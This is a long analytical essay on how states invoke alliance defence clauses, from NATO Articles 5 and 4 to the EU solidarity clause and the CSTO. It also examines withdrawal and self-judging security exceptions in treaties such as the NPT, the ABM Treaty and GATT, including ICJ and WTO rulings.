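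The air patrols lasted from 9 October 2001 until mid-May 2002. Seven aircraft and 830 crew members from 13 countries flew more than 360 sorties, or fewer than two a day. This was the first Article 5 operation, and it sent mostly European crews to guard the United States, although the treaty's drafters in 1949 had expected the United States to defend Europe. A naval patrol of the Mediterranean began on 26 October 2001 and continued until 2016.

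Two other alliances responded to the same attacks. Australia invoked the ANZUS treaty on 14 September, for the first time, and later sent special forces to Afghanistan. On 21 September the foreign ministers of the Rio Treaty countries declared that the attacks on the United States were attacks on all American states. Most Latin American governments sent no troops, and Mexico gave notice a year later that it was leaving the treaty. Rio Treaty members had also been free to choose their response in 1982, when the ministers asked them to give Argentina whatever support each judged appropriate in the Falklands war. The United States, a party to the treaty, supported Britain.

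### Why France chose the EU clause

On 13 November 2015, Islamic State gunmen and suicide bombers killed 130 people in and around Paris. Three days later, President François Hollande announced that France would be the first state to invoke Article 42(7) of the Treaty on European Union, one of three clauses he could have chosen.

Invoking NATO's Article 5 would have brought the alliance into the war in Syria just as Hollande was trying to win Russian cooperation against the Islamic State. France would also have needed consensus in the North Atlantic Council for any joint action. The EU's solidarity clause, Article 222 of a separate EU treaty, explicitly covers terrorist attacks, but it concerns help on the territory of the state that was attacked. Under rules adopted in 2014, a government can invoke it only if it considers its own capabilities clearly overwhelmed. The clause also gives EU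 institutions a role in the response. France was coping at home and wanted other countries to join its operations in Syria and Iraq or relieve its troops in Africa.

On 17 November the French defence minister, Jean-Yves Le Drian, asked his EU counterparts in Brussels for aid under Article 42(7), and all of them expressed support. The EU's foreign policy chief, Federica Mogherini, said no formal decision was necessary. France then negotiated with each government separately.

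Countries' contributions varied widely. Britain's parliament voted on 2 December to extend air strikes from Iraq to Syria. Two days later Germany's parliament approved up to 1,200 troops, with reconnaissance jets, a tanker aircraft and a frigate, but German crews would not carry out air strikes. Germany also agreed to send up to 650 soldiers to the UN mission in Mali, and the Netherlands extended its own air strikes to eastern Syria early in 2016. Smaller countries mostly offered people for missions in Africa and Lebanon.

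It is hard to tell how much of this help came because of the clause. The British prime minister, David Cameron, already wanted to bomb Islamic State targets in Syria, and governments might have helped after such an attack without any treaty. Within four days of the attack, the invocation gave them a legal and political reason to present to their parliaments. It gave France no means of objecting if a partner contributed little.

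### Troops for Kazakhstan, a mission for Armenia

The Collective Security Treaty Organization (CSTO) is a Russian-led alliance of former Soviet states. In 2022 two members asked it for help, and it sent troops only to the one with the weaker claim.

Protests over fuel prices began in western Kazakhstan on 2 January 2022 and turned into riots in Almaty, the largest city. On 5 January President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev asked the CSTO for help, blaming terrorist gangs trained abroad. The alliance agreed within hours. About 2,500 troops, most of them Russian, guarded airports and government buildings, and they had all left by 19 January. Kazakhstan never produced much public evidence of a foreign attack.

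In June 2010, when ethnic violence killed hundreds of people in southern Kyrgyzstan, the interim government had also asked Russia for troops. Russia's president, Dmitry Medvedev, replied that only an attack from outside would trigger the treaty, and the CSTO sent none. The members amended the treaty that December to mention threats to stability. The new wording made the 2022 decision easier to defend, though the treaty still required an armed attack.

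On the night of 12 September 2022, Azerbaijan shelled towns inside Armenia's internationally recognised territory and seized some positions there. More than 200 Armenians died. Armenia invoked Article 4 of the Collective Security Treaty and asked for military help. The CSTO sent its secretary general, Stanislav Zas, on a fact-finding mission but offered no troops. In November the Armenian prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, refused to sign the alliance's summit declaration because it did not condemn the attack, and in February 2024 he said Armenia had frozen its participation. The European Union, which had no duty to defend Armenia, put unarmed observers on the border within about six weeks of the fighting.

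Political interests explain why the CSTO intervened in Kazakhstan but not in Armenia better than the treaty's wording does. Russia wanted a stable and friendly government in Kazakhstan, and the operation there was short and met little resistance. Defending Armenia would have meant confronting Azerbaijan and possibly its ally Turkey while Russian forces were retreating in Ukraine. The alliance also decides by consensus, and Belarus and Kazakhstan had good relations with Azerbaijan. The CSTO's defenders could say that an invasion was hard to establish because Armenia and Azerbaijan had never agreed on exactly where their border ran. That might excuse inaction over a disputed hilltop, but Azerbaijan had also struck the resort town of Jermuk, well inside Armenia.

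### Consultations under NATO's Article 4

Governments often want their allies' attention without claiming to have suffered an armed attack. Article 4 of NATO's treaty requires the allies to consult each other whenever, "in the opinion of any of them", an ally's territory, independence or security is threatened. One government's opinion is enough to trigger this duty, which only requires the allies to talk.

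Consultation can still lead to military help, sometimes after a dispute. In February 2003, before the American invasion of Iraq, Turkey invoked Article 4 because it feared Iraqi missiles. France, Germany and Belgium had been blocking plans to defend Turkey, arguing that the plans would imply war was inevitable. The allies bypassed France by moving the decision to a committee it did not belong to, and then sent radar aircraft and Patriot air defence missiles.

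Poland invoked Article 4 on 10 September 2025, after about 20 Russian drones entered its airspace. NATO began a new operation to strengthen air defences on its eastern flank two days later. Estonia followed on 19 September, when three Russian fighters spent 12 minutes in its airspace. Ананьева (2026), in *В НАТО призвали страны реже запрашивать консультации по статье 4*, a report by the Russian state outlet Vesti, counts three uses since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, the latest by Poland and Estonia. By that count, no ally used Article 4 in the first eleven months of 2026, including over Iran.

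Poland came close that November. On the 20th, PBS News' *NATO calls Russian missiles landing in Poland a 'grave violation' of airspace* (2026) reported that two Russian missiles and a suspected drone had come down in Poland. By 1 December the count had risen to three missiles. According to ABC News' *Russian missile incident in Poland poses a new challenge to NATO* (2026), Polish prosecutors identified them as cruise missiles made in Dubna, Russia. They fell about 35 kilometres from European troops training for a possible post-war mission in Ukraine. Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, called the incident a probable provocation, and Russia denied responsibility.

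Poland at first wanted to invoke Article 4 but settled for an emergency session of the Council on 23 November, according to Kommersant's *Польша не задействовала статью 4 Устава НАТО после прилета ракет и дрона* (2026). Two days later, Kommersant's *Rapporteur* (2026) relayed a report by the news outlet Rapporteur that the secretary general's office had advised allies to invoke the article sparingly, for fear that frequent use would make it meaningless.

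The advice is understandable, but it shows how little Article 4 adds legally. The ambassadors met anyway and approved air support for Poland (Świerczyński's *Po rosyjskiej prowokacji. Czy NATO reaguje zbyt łagodnie?* (2026)). Invoking the article mainly signals that a government considers the threat unusually serious, and the signal weakens with repetition. EU defence ministers have nonetheless discussed creating their own emergency consultation mechanism for sabotage and other hybrid attacks (The Insider's *EU weighs NATO Article 4-style mechanism to coordinate response to hybrid attacks* (2026)).

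Deciding what to do about the next missile was harder. Poland's foreign minister, Radek Sikorski, argued that shooting one down over Ukraine, at Ukraine's request, would be self-defence. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, said on 1 December that the allies had no consensus on this. NATO had sent a surveillance plane, and its top commander was considering what else to deploy.

### Whether plans and troops supply the certainty

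These cases suggest that defence clauses are easy to invoke partly because invoking one commits nobody to a particular response. Germany could accept France's request in 2015 without agreeing to carry out air strikes, and the allies that hesitated in 2001 could still join the decision. If Article 5 had required every ally to send combat troops, some of them would probably have disputed whether a terrorist attack was an armed attack. The drawback is that the state under attack cannot know beforehand what help it will get.

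NATO's supporters object that this argument considers only the text. Article 3 requires the allies to maintain their capacity to resist attack, and they have prepared for war together since 1949. They stationed troops across Europe during the Cold War, and NATO now has multinational land forces in eight countries on its eastern flank, from Estonia to Bulgaria. An army that invaded Estonia would soon be fighting soldiers from other allied countries, whose governments would find it hard to respond with only a statement of sympathy. On this view, the deployments make the promise specific, which the United States refused to do in writing.

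The argument is persuasive for an invasion, which the allies have mainly planned for, but weaker for events they have not planned for. In 2001 the allies had to work out their response in the weeks after the attack. In November 2026 the forces already in Poland could not stop the missiles or settle whether to fire at the next ones over Ukraine.

Armenia's experience shows that stationed troops are not enough by themselves. Russia had a large military base at Gyumri and the CSTO had a rapid reaction force, but neither the Russian troops there nor the CSTO force fought when Azerbaijan attacked in September 2022. Gyumri was far from the fighting, so Azerbaijan could attack without hitting Russian soldiers. NATO's eastern deployments, by contrast, are meant to be in an invader's way.

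A government can also withdraw troops without amending a treaty. About 80,000 American troops are usually in Europe, and the Trump administration intends to reduce the number. ABC News reported that the Pentagon had delayed its review of those deployments and that Rutte could not say when it would happen. The review will not change the text of Article 5, but countries on the eastern flank may have to revise their estimate of the help they would receive under it.

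## Withdrawal for extraordinary events

Many arms control treaties let a government withdraw only if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its country's most important interests. By contrast, any NATO member can leave on a year's notice without giving a reason. North Korea and the United States both used an extraordinary-events clause in the early 2000s, and no court or council ever ruled on whether their reasons were good enough.

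### How the clause works

Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is the best-known version. A government that wants to leave must take four steps:

1. It decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject matter have occurred.
2. It decides that these events have "jeopardized the supreme interests of its country".
3. It notifies all the other parties and the UN Security Council, and includes a statement of the events.
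4. It waits three months, during which the treaty still binds it.

This clause is self-judging, meaning the state decides for itself whether the condition for withdrawal is met. The lawyer Egon Schwelb, quoted in *Interpreting the Withdrawal Clause in Arms Control Treaties*, accepted this but insisted that the state decide in good faith.

The wording comes from the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Nielsen and Simpson (2004), in *The NPT Withdrawal Clause and its Negotiating History*, describe three situations that the test-ban negotiators discussed: a party breaks the ban, a test by a country outside the treaty threatens a party's security, or nobody can tell who carried out an explosion. The Soviet Union did not want to name countries likely to stay outside the treaty, such as China, so the negotiators settled on a vaguer phrase that covered all three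 situations.

The 1963 treaty required three months' notice to the other parties, but no explanation. The NPT's drafters added the written statement and the notice to the Security Council. Brazil objected that the Council would include states outside the treaty, and Romania thought a government should not have to give its reasons. Other states wanted a stricter or more detailed test for withdrawal. Egypt proposed allowing withdrawal only if a state broke the treaty or supplied nuclear weapons to another state. Nigeria wanted to list specific grounds, including other countries' failure to join.

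The drafters kept the vague wording, which suited West Germany and Italy. Both worried about giving up nuclear weapons indefinitely when NATO might not last, and the clause let them assume they could leave the treaty if the alliance dissolved. The American secretary of state, Dean Rusk, mentioned NATO's dissolution and the outbreak of war as grounds for withdrawal.

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union used the same test and required six months' notice. Finke's survey shows that the formula spread widely in arms control but that environmental treaties do not use it.

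| Treaty | Ground for leaving | Notice | Who has used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | None needed, after about 14 years | 2 years | Japan |
| NPT, 1968 | Extraordinary events | 3 months | North Korea |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Extraordinary events | 6 months | United States |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Extraordinary events | 3 months | Nobody |
| Ozone treaties, 1985 and 1987 | None needed, after 4 years | 1 year | Nobody |
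| START, 1991 | Extraordinary events | 6 months | Nobody |
| New START, 2010 | Extraordinary events | 3 months | Nobody, though Russia suspended it |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | None needed, after 3 years | 1 year | United States, twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Extraordinary events | 12 months | Nobody |

When one state withdraws from a treaty with many parties, the treaty usually stays in force for the others. The naval treaty, which limited the size of warships, was an exception because Japan's notice ended it for every party.

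### North Korea's one remaining day

North Korea gave notice on 12 March 1993, citing a joint American and South Korean military exercise and the IAEA's demand for a special inspection at Yongbyon, which North Korea said rested on intelligence that the United States had fabricated.

The inspection demand was unusual and clearly concerned the treaty's subject matter. But if such a demand counts as an extraordinary event, a state can create its own grounds for leaving by giving inspectors reason for suspicion. The exercise is a weaker ground because the two allies had held it in most years since the 1970s.

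The Security Council had three months to respond. According to Bunn and Rhinelander, in *NPT Withdrawal*, most members seemed ready to demand that North Korea stay in the treaty, but China opposed this, and the Council only called on North Korea to admit inspectors. Talks with the United States then led North Korea to suspend its withdrawal on the 89th day, according to the Acronym Institute. In a joint statement with the United States, North Korea said the suspension would last "as long as it considers necessary".

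On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next day. It argued that all but one day of the notice period had already run in 1993 (Bunn and Timerbaev, 2005). North Korea denied any intention of making nuclear weapons (PBS NewsHour, *North Korea Says It Will Withdraw From Global Nuclear Arms Treaty*, 2003), but it tested one in 2006.

North Korea's claim that it needed only one more day of notice is weak. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state revoke a notice of withdrawal before it takes effect, but neither that convention nor the NPT lets a state pause a notice and restart it ten years later. If states could do this, a government could keep a notice one day from completion indefinitely, and the other parties would never get their three months to respond. North Korea can point out that the United States agreed to the word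 "suspend" in 1993, but two states cannot change a notice period owed to all the parties.

Kirgis (2003), in *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, doubts that the missing notice made the withdrawal void. Article X words the three months' notice as a promise rather than a condition of leaving, so breaking it might only entitle other states to compensation for any harm. Alternatively, the withdrawal might have taken effect in April 2003, once the three months had passed, but on either view North Korea is no longer a party.

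The 2003 announcement cited American hostility, including an alleged plan for a pre-emptive nuclear attack. Such a plan, if real, would easily satisfy Article X. Kirgis argues that the truth of the allegation is not the legal question, because the treaty leaves the decision to the withdrawing state and has no procedure for testing its good faith.

The other parties have never settled whether North Korea is still a member of the treaty. Many do not recognise its withdrawal, but the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT* notes that the treaty's depositary governments had issued no statement on it. When the parties met in 2003, the chairman kept North Korea's nameplate himself so that nobody had to decide on its membership.

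Bunn, who had helped negotiate the NPT for the United States, and Rhinelander argue that the Security Council may delay or forbid a withdrawal that threatens peace. When Brazil complained that the new wording limited the right to withdraw, the Soviet negotiator agreed and justified the limit by the Council's responsibility for peace. The Council's power to do this comes from the UN Charter, however, and any permanent member can veto its use. China again blocked action in 2003.

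### The American exit from the ABM Treaty

The ABM Treaty restricted defences against long-range missiles, so that neither side could hope to survive a nuclear war that it started. On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush gave notice that the United States would leave. He said the treaty prevented the government from developing ways to protect Americans from missile attacks by terrorists or "rogue" states. He also argued that the Soviet Union, the other original party, no longer existed. The withdrawal took effect six months later.

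These reasons related to the treaty's subject, but they fitted the rest of the clause less well. The clause requires that events *have jeopardized* a country's supreme interests, but Bush was describing attacks that might happen. During the NPT talks, Brazil had proposed letting a state leave over circumstances that "may affect" its interests, and the drafters did not adopt that wording. The hijackers of September 2001 had used airliners, which a missile defence would not have stopped. On the other hand, withdrawal takes six months, so the right would be useless to a government that had to wait until a missile had been launched.

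Nobody could rule on these questions. The treaty's joint commission could discuss disputes but not decide them. In the United States, 32 members of the House of Representatives sued because Bush had not asked Congress, and a federal judge dismissed the case without deciding whether Bush had needed to.

In *Withdrawal from arms control treaties*, Ahlström found neither country's explanation persuasive and concluded that the duty to explain had not restrained either of them. The United States left the ABM Treaty because its planned missile defences would have violated it, and North Korea left the NPT after violating it. Ahlström also thought that neither country had suffered for leaving, which might make it easier for others to follow. The claim that neither suffered is slightly too strong for the United States, because the day after its withdrawal took effect, Russia announced that it no longer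 considered itself bound by START II, an agreement to cut nuclear weapons that had never entered into force.

### Landmines and the war in Ukraine

A state can withdraw from the 1997 convention that bans anti-personnel landmines even if no extraordinary events have occurred. It must explain its reasons in full and wait six months. If it is in an armed conflict when the six months end, it stays bound until the conflict is over.

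Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all gave notice in 2025 that they would leave the Ottawa Treaty because of the threat from Russia. None was at war, so all five left on schedule. Poland was the last, on 20 February 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026).

Ukraine, which Russia had invaded, could not leave the same way during the war, so it declared that it was suspending the convention until the war ended. The convention gives it no right to do this, as Canada, the United Nations and legal experts have pointed out. The delay rule thus affected Ukraine but not the five countries that only feared an invasion.

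### Suspension, breach and changed circumstances

A state that withdraws from a treaty is no longer a party, while a state that suspends it remains a party but the treaty stops operating for a time. Under the Vienna Convention, a state may suspend a treaty if the treaty allows it or all the parties consent, and Ukraine had neither basis.

A state may also be able to suspend or end a treaty after another party's material breach, which is a repudiation of the treaty or a violation of a provision essential to its purpose. If the treaty has only two parties, the injured party can do either. In a larger treaty, the other parties can end it only by unanimous agreement. One state acting alone can at most suspend it, and only if the breach specially affects that state or radically changes every party's position. Ukraine could not use this rule against Russia under the landmine convention, because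 Russia never joined the convention and so could not breach it.

The United States used both routes in 2019 to leave the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. Forss, in *The breakdown of nuclear arms control and its implications*, records that Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced the withdrawal on 1 February and that Russia responded in kind the next day. The withdrawal clause required extraordinary events and six months' notice. The United States also suspended its obligations from 2 February, citing Russia's breach, so it did not have to observe the limits during those six months.

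Russia suspended New START in February 2023, accusing the United States of violations. Russia could have withdrawn on three months' notice. Suspension let it withhold data and keep inspectors out while promising to stay within the treaty's limits on warheads. The United States called the suspension legally invalid, but again no court could rule on it.

The last route, a fundamental change of circumstances, is much narrower than an extraordinary-events clause. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the duties they still have to perform. A state cannot rely on a change that its own breach caused. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's argument that the end of communism released it from a treaty with Czechoslovakia to dam the Danube. Ukraine would struggle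 to meet the first condition, because the landmine convention's rule on armed conflict shows that the drafters had foreseen war.

### Iran's threat to leave the NPT

Iranian officials warned in September 2025 that Iran might leave the NPT if UN sanctions returned, according to Security Council Report. The sanctions returned, but Iran stayed in the treaty. On 28 February 2026 Israel and the United States attacked Iran again. A June agreement to end the war allowed 60 days for talks, which ran out in August without a settlement.

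Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said in September that Iran had not decided whether to leave the NPT and that the decision depended on American behaviour (Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026)). Members of parliament were already promoting a withdrawal bill (Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026)). On 23 November Ebrahim Azizi, the head of parliament's national security committee, said that parliament would pass a law quickly once the leadership decided, according to the Russian parliamentary newspaper (Парламентская газета's *Fars* (2026)).

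Iran's case under Article X would be stronger than North Korea's. Foreign air forces have bombed its nuclear sites, an extraordinary event that is closely related to the treaty's subject and obviously endangers the country. But Iran would have difficulty showing good faith, because the IAEA's board found it in breach of its safeguards obligations shortly before the first attacks in June 2025. It would also struggle to claim that a treaty against nuclear weapons threatens its interests while maintaining that it does not want them.

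If Iran gave notice, the Security Council would have three months to respond. In resolution 1887, adopted in 2009, the Council agreed to address any NPT withdrawal without delay and affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving. It did not adopt Germany's earlier proposal to bar a state from leaving while it was violating the treaty. China and Russia could veto any Council attempt to stop Iran.

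### Whether easy exit is worth its price

Negotiators include withdrawal clauses partly to attract members, since a government risks less by joining if it can leave when its rivals cheat. *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos, 2016) found withdrawal provisions in 70 per cent of a sample of international agreements. Only 13 agreements, about 6 per cent, had no withdrawal provision, time limit or escape clause. An escape clause lets a state temporarily set aside some duties without leaving the agreement.

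A long notice period protects the members that stay by discouraging a state from leaving suddenly for a quick advantage and by giving the others time to prepare. Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, studied 86 agreements and found that notice periods tended to be longer where states had a stronger incentive to break their promises. Finke recommends four months for an AI agreement and calculates that this would be only at the 28th percentile of that sample. The NPT's three months is therefore short, even though a secret weapons programme offers a large advantage. Governments probably accept short periods in arms control because they want to be able to respond quickly if a rival cheats.

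Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, tested whether withdrawal terms affect membership, using 619 environmental agreements and focusing on 2004 to 2014. States were more likely to sign agreements with relatively long notice periods, though few agreements had them. They also preferred the types of withdrawal clause they had accepted before. These findings give little support to the idea that easy exit attracts members. Governments seem to value protection against other states' sudden departures as well as their own freedom to leave. However, environmental treaties may be a poor guide to arms control, because a state that leaves one rarely creates an immediate military danger for the other members.

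The NPT's history is better evidence that a right to leave attracts members. That right helped reassure West Germany and Italy, and American negotiators insisted that the Senate would not approve the treaty without it. The treaty now has about 190 parties, and in more than half a century only one has announced its withdrawal.

Critics can answer that this one state, North Korea, was the kind the treaty most needed to keep. Leaving also has a practical legal effect, because North Korea's inspection agreement with the IAEA lasted only while it was a party to the NPT. Park, in *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, replies that the treaty had already helped by exposing North Korea's violations, which made UN action and diplomacy possible.

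Leaving out the withdrawal clause would probably not have held North Korea to its promises. In 1997 it tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no such clause. The UN Secretary-General replied that it could leave only if every other party agreed, so it is still legally bound, but its treatment of its citizens remains among the worst in the world. A longer notice period would not have helped much, since North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors without waiting for any notice to run out.

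Germany also proposed in 2004 that nuclear equipment and know-how a state had obtained as an NPT member should stay under inspection permanently, even if the state left. Governments could still withdraw, but withdrawal would be less useful to one that had joined to acquire the technology. The proposal would have done less to restrain North Korea, which had copied its Yongbyon reactor from a published British design and probably mined most of its own uranium.

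## Who decides whether a trigger has been met

North Korea and the United States never had to defend their withdrawals before an international court. But international judges have ruled on similar clauses in treaties on trade, friendship and criminal investigations. Their decisions show how much discretion a state has when a treaty lets it judge whether a condition is met.

### Three grades of review

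Suppose a treaty lets a government ban food imports during a health emergency, and a government does so after three cases of cholera. The treaty could allow three grades of review:

- **The government's judgement is final.** Nobody can ask whether three cases amount to an emergency.
- **A court tests for good faith.** It asks whether the government honestly believed there was an emergency and acted for that reason, and not to protect its own farmers. The court may think three cases are too few and still accept the ban.
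- **A court decides afresh.** It makes up its own mind about the three cases, and the government can lose even if it was sincere.

A self-judging clause prevents a tribunal from deciding afresh whether a trigger has been met, but lawyers disagree about whether the tribunal can still review whether the state acted in good faith. Briese (2009) compared such clauses with the discretion officials have under national law in Commonwealth countries, the United States, France and Germany. Courts in those countries can often review how an official used a power without making the decision themselves.

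### "Necessary" and "considers necessary"

In April 1984 Nicaragua sued the United States over the mining of its ports, attacks on its oil installations and American support for the contra rebels. It later added the American trade embargo to its complaint. A 1956 treaty between the two countries guaranteed freedom of commerce and navigation, but allowed measures "necessary to protect" a party's "essential security interests".

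The International Court of Justice held in 1986 that it could decide for itself whether the American measures were necessary. It contrasted the 1956 treaty with the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods, which allows action that a state "considers necessary". The 1956 treaty did not include the word "considers", so the question was not for the United States alone to decide.

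The Court then asked whether the risk to American security was reasonable, and whether the measures were necessary and not merely useful. The mining and the attacks could not possibly meet this test. The embargo looked more defensible, because President Ronald Reagan had formally found on 1 May 1985 that Nicaragua's policies threatened American security. But the United States had been criticising the same policies for four years, and the Court had no evidence of how they had become a threat that month. The United States offered none, because it had stopped taking part in the case.

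Under GATT's wording, the embargo might well have been upheld, since a formal presidential finding is some evidence of a sincere belief. The finding would not have helped much to justify the mining, which took place more than a year earlier.

In 2008 the Court applied a clause with the weaker wording. Djibouti had asked France for the file on the death in Djibouti of Bernard Borrel, a French magistrate. A 1986 convention required the two countries to help each other's criminal investigations, but either could refuse a request that it "considers" likely to harm its security or other essential interests. The French investigating judge refused because the file contained declassified intelligence documents.

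In *Questions of Mutual Assistance* (2008), the International Court of Justice accepted that France had very wide discretion to refuse to hand over a file, but held that it still had to act in good faith. The judges upheld the refusal because the right authority had made the decision and its reasons were of a kind the convention allowed. They did not ask whether handing over the file would really have harmed France. They noted that the investigating judge had not explained why she could not send part of the file, but accepted France's later explanation that intelligence material appeared throughout it.

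France still lost on a different point, because the convention required reasons for any refusal and the French ambassador had written only that France was "not in a position to comply". Djibouti learned the reasons in July 2007, more than two years after the decision, when France filed its written defence. The Court held that France had to give a brief explanation, and that naming the relevant clause would not have been enough. Giving reasons lets a state show its good faith and lets the other side see whether a narrower request might succeed. France kept its right to refuse despite the breach.

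Good faith may require more than an honest motive. *Declaration of Judge Keith* relies on the Court's earlier ruling on the Danube dams, under which a state must apply a treaty reasonably and in a way that allows its purpose to be achieved.

### What the trade panel left to Russia

In 2019, judges considered the wording that the Court had mentioned in passing in 1986. Russia had restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. From January 2016 it made lorries and trains detour through Belarus and carry special seals and registration cards, and from July it banned some goods altogether. Ukraine complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), which appoints panels of three to rule on trade disputes.

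Russia relied on GATT's security exception, Article XXI. The relevant part covers any action that a state "considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", if the state takes it "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". Russia argued that the whole clause was self-judging and that the panel therefore had no power to examine its claim.

The panel's report, WTO's *Russia* (2019), set out three ways to read "which it considers". The phrase might govern only the word "necessary", it might also govern "essential security interests", or, on Russia's reading, the widest, it might govern the existence of an emergency too. The panel rejected Russia's reading because the list of circumstances is there to limit a state's discretion, and it would limit nothing if each state decided whether the circumstances existed. The drafting history also supported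 the rejection. In 1947 an American delegate had warned that too broad an exception would let countries pass off commercial measures as security measures.

The result was a different test for each part of the sentence.

| Words | Who decides | What the panel asked |
|---|---|---|
| "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations" | The panel | Was there an emergency, and did Russia act during it? |
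| "its essential security interests" | Russia, in good faith | Had Russia described its interests clearly enough to show that they were genuine? |
| "which it considers necessary" | Russia, within a loose limit | Was it at least plausible that the measures protected those interests? |

The panel defined an emergency as armed conflict or the danger of it, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. It excluded ordinary political or economic disputes. The panel used public evidence to find that an emergency existed. The UN General Assembly had recognised that the situation involved armed conflict, and several countries had imposed sanctions on Russia over it. All the disputed restrictions were introduced after the emergency began.

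Russia had said little about the interests at stake beyond mentioning the security of its border. The panel called this "minimally satisfactory" because a state next to an armed conflict has little need to explain its security concerns. A government has to explain more when the situation is further from war.

Under the last test, minimum plausibility, measures fail if they are so remote from the emergency that nobody could believe the state adopted them to protect its security. Ukraine argued that Russia was punishing it for a trade agreement with the European Union. The panel thought this was part of the explanation, but that Ukraine's turn towards the EU was itself connected to the crisis. It found that restricting traffic across a tense border was a believable response, and ruled for Russia.

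The test is easy to meet. The measure does not have to work or be the least harmful one available. The panel also treated responsibility for the emergency as irrelevant, so Russia could rely on a crisis that followed its own seizure of Crimea.

### A claim that partly failed and one that failed outright

Saudi Arabia cut all relations with Qatar in June 2017. Soon afterwards a pirate service called beoutQ began selling Saudi viewers the sports broadcasts of beIN, a Qatari company. According to evidence in the WTO panel's report, investigators bought beoutQ receivers in 24 shops in three Saudi cities in November 2017. Qatar complained that beIN could not hire Saudi lawyers to sue and that the Saudi authorities had not prosecuted anyone. The WTO's agreement on intellectual property has a security exception worded the same as GATT's.

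The panel's ruling of June 2020 used the tests from the Russian case. It found that the break in relations was an emergency and examined the two failures separately. As The National's *WTO rules on TV piracy dispute between Saudi Arabia and Qatar* reported, the panel accepted that Saudi Arabia could stop beIN from bringing its own civil action. A government that wants to end all dealings with a country might plausibly keep that country's companies out of its courts. But prosecuting beoutQ would not have required Saudi officials to deal with Qataris, and the piracy also hurt sports leagues elsewhere that had no part in the dispute. The panel found no plausible link between the failure to prosecute and Saudi security, so it rejected that part of the defence.

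The United States lost at an earlier step. In 2018 it imposed duties of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium, citing national security and worldwide overcapacity. The panel that heard China's complaint found that the United States had not acted in time of war or any other emergency in international relations, so the panel did not need to ask whether the duties were plausible security measures (WTO, 2022). Norway, Switzerland and Turkey won parallel cases the same day.

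Neither ruling took full effect. A losing party can appeal, and a report is not binding while under appeal. The WTO's Appellate Body has had too few members to hear a case since December 2019 because the United States blocked new appointments. Saudi Arabia appealed in July 2020, and the United States announced its appeal in January 2023. *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports* explains that the US appeal put the disputes on hold indefinitely and left the United States free to keep the duties.

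### The American position in 2026

The US trade representative's office (USTR, 2022) rejected the steel rulings the day they appeared, stating that the United States had held for over 70 years that the WTO cannot review questions of national security. In March 2026, the United States called on members in *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026) to adopt an official interpretation of the security exception under which each state would decide for itself whether its action was necessary and whether an emergency existed. A panel faced with such a claim would only "note the invocation", according to the International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026).

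An official interpretation needs the votes of three-quarters of the WTO's members, or 125 of 166, and the United States is far from having that many. *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception*, a law review article by trade lawyers, finds no support for the American reading in the exception's text, purpose or drafting history. A shorter version of the article says the country stands "largely alone". Ministers met in Cameroon days after the proposal, but relatively little came of the meeting, according to Policy Interns' *Wishing to Overhaul American-Led WTO Reform Post MC14* (2026).

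Panels can therefore still review security claims, but a government that loses can file an appeal that the appeals body cannot hear. In practice, a state willing to do this makes the final decision on its own security claim, whatever the treaty text means.

### Should states judge for themselves?

The terms a government will sign seem to depend on how heavy the duty is and what the government gets in return. Defenders of self-judging clauses argue that governments will not sign treaties that affect their security if foreign judges make the final decision, and the history of the NPT's exit clause supports them. But the United States accepted the plain word "necessary" in 1956, and 193 states have accepted chemical weapons inspections that none of them can veto alone. Governments also find it easier to accept review than to keep accepting it. The United States gave notice to end the 1956 treaty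 on the day it announced the embargo, and five months later it withdrew its general consent to the Court's jurisdiction.

Another argument is that judges cannot weigh evidence they are not allowed to see. GATT lets a state withhold information if disclosing it would harm its security, and few governments would give intelligence files to a panel of trade experts. Secrecy caused less difficulty in the actual cases than this argument suggests. The panel in the Russian case relied on UN resolutions and other public facts, and France satisfied the good-faith test without releasing a single document. Secrecy is a more serious obstacle when only intelligence can reveal that the condition exists, as with a hidden weapons laboratory.

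The United States adds that review is futile, because no government will drop a measure that it believes its security requires. The steel duties support this claim. The evidence from Nicaragua is mixed. After the Court ordered an end to the mining, nobody complained of further mining, though the order may not have been the reason, and American support for the contras continued. A ruling can matter even if the loser ignores it. Under WTO rules, for example, the winning state can get permission to retaliate in proportion to its losses.

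The argument for review is that a duty does not bind a state that can decide for itself what the duty means. The panel in the Russian case reasoned that Russia's reading would make trade obligations depend on the "mere expression of the unilateral will" of each member. But it also found that most governments had used the exception with restraint, mainly in armed conflicts and acute crises. *Security Exception in WTO Law* describes a "culture of restraint" and argues that members should settle such disputes by cooperating instead of forcing panels to rule. So a self-judging duty can still influence behaviour, because governments care about their reputations and do not want others to copy a bad excuse. This restraint lasts only while the major powers keep to it, and the steel tariffs suggest that one of them can end it with a single decision.

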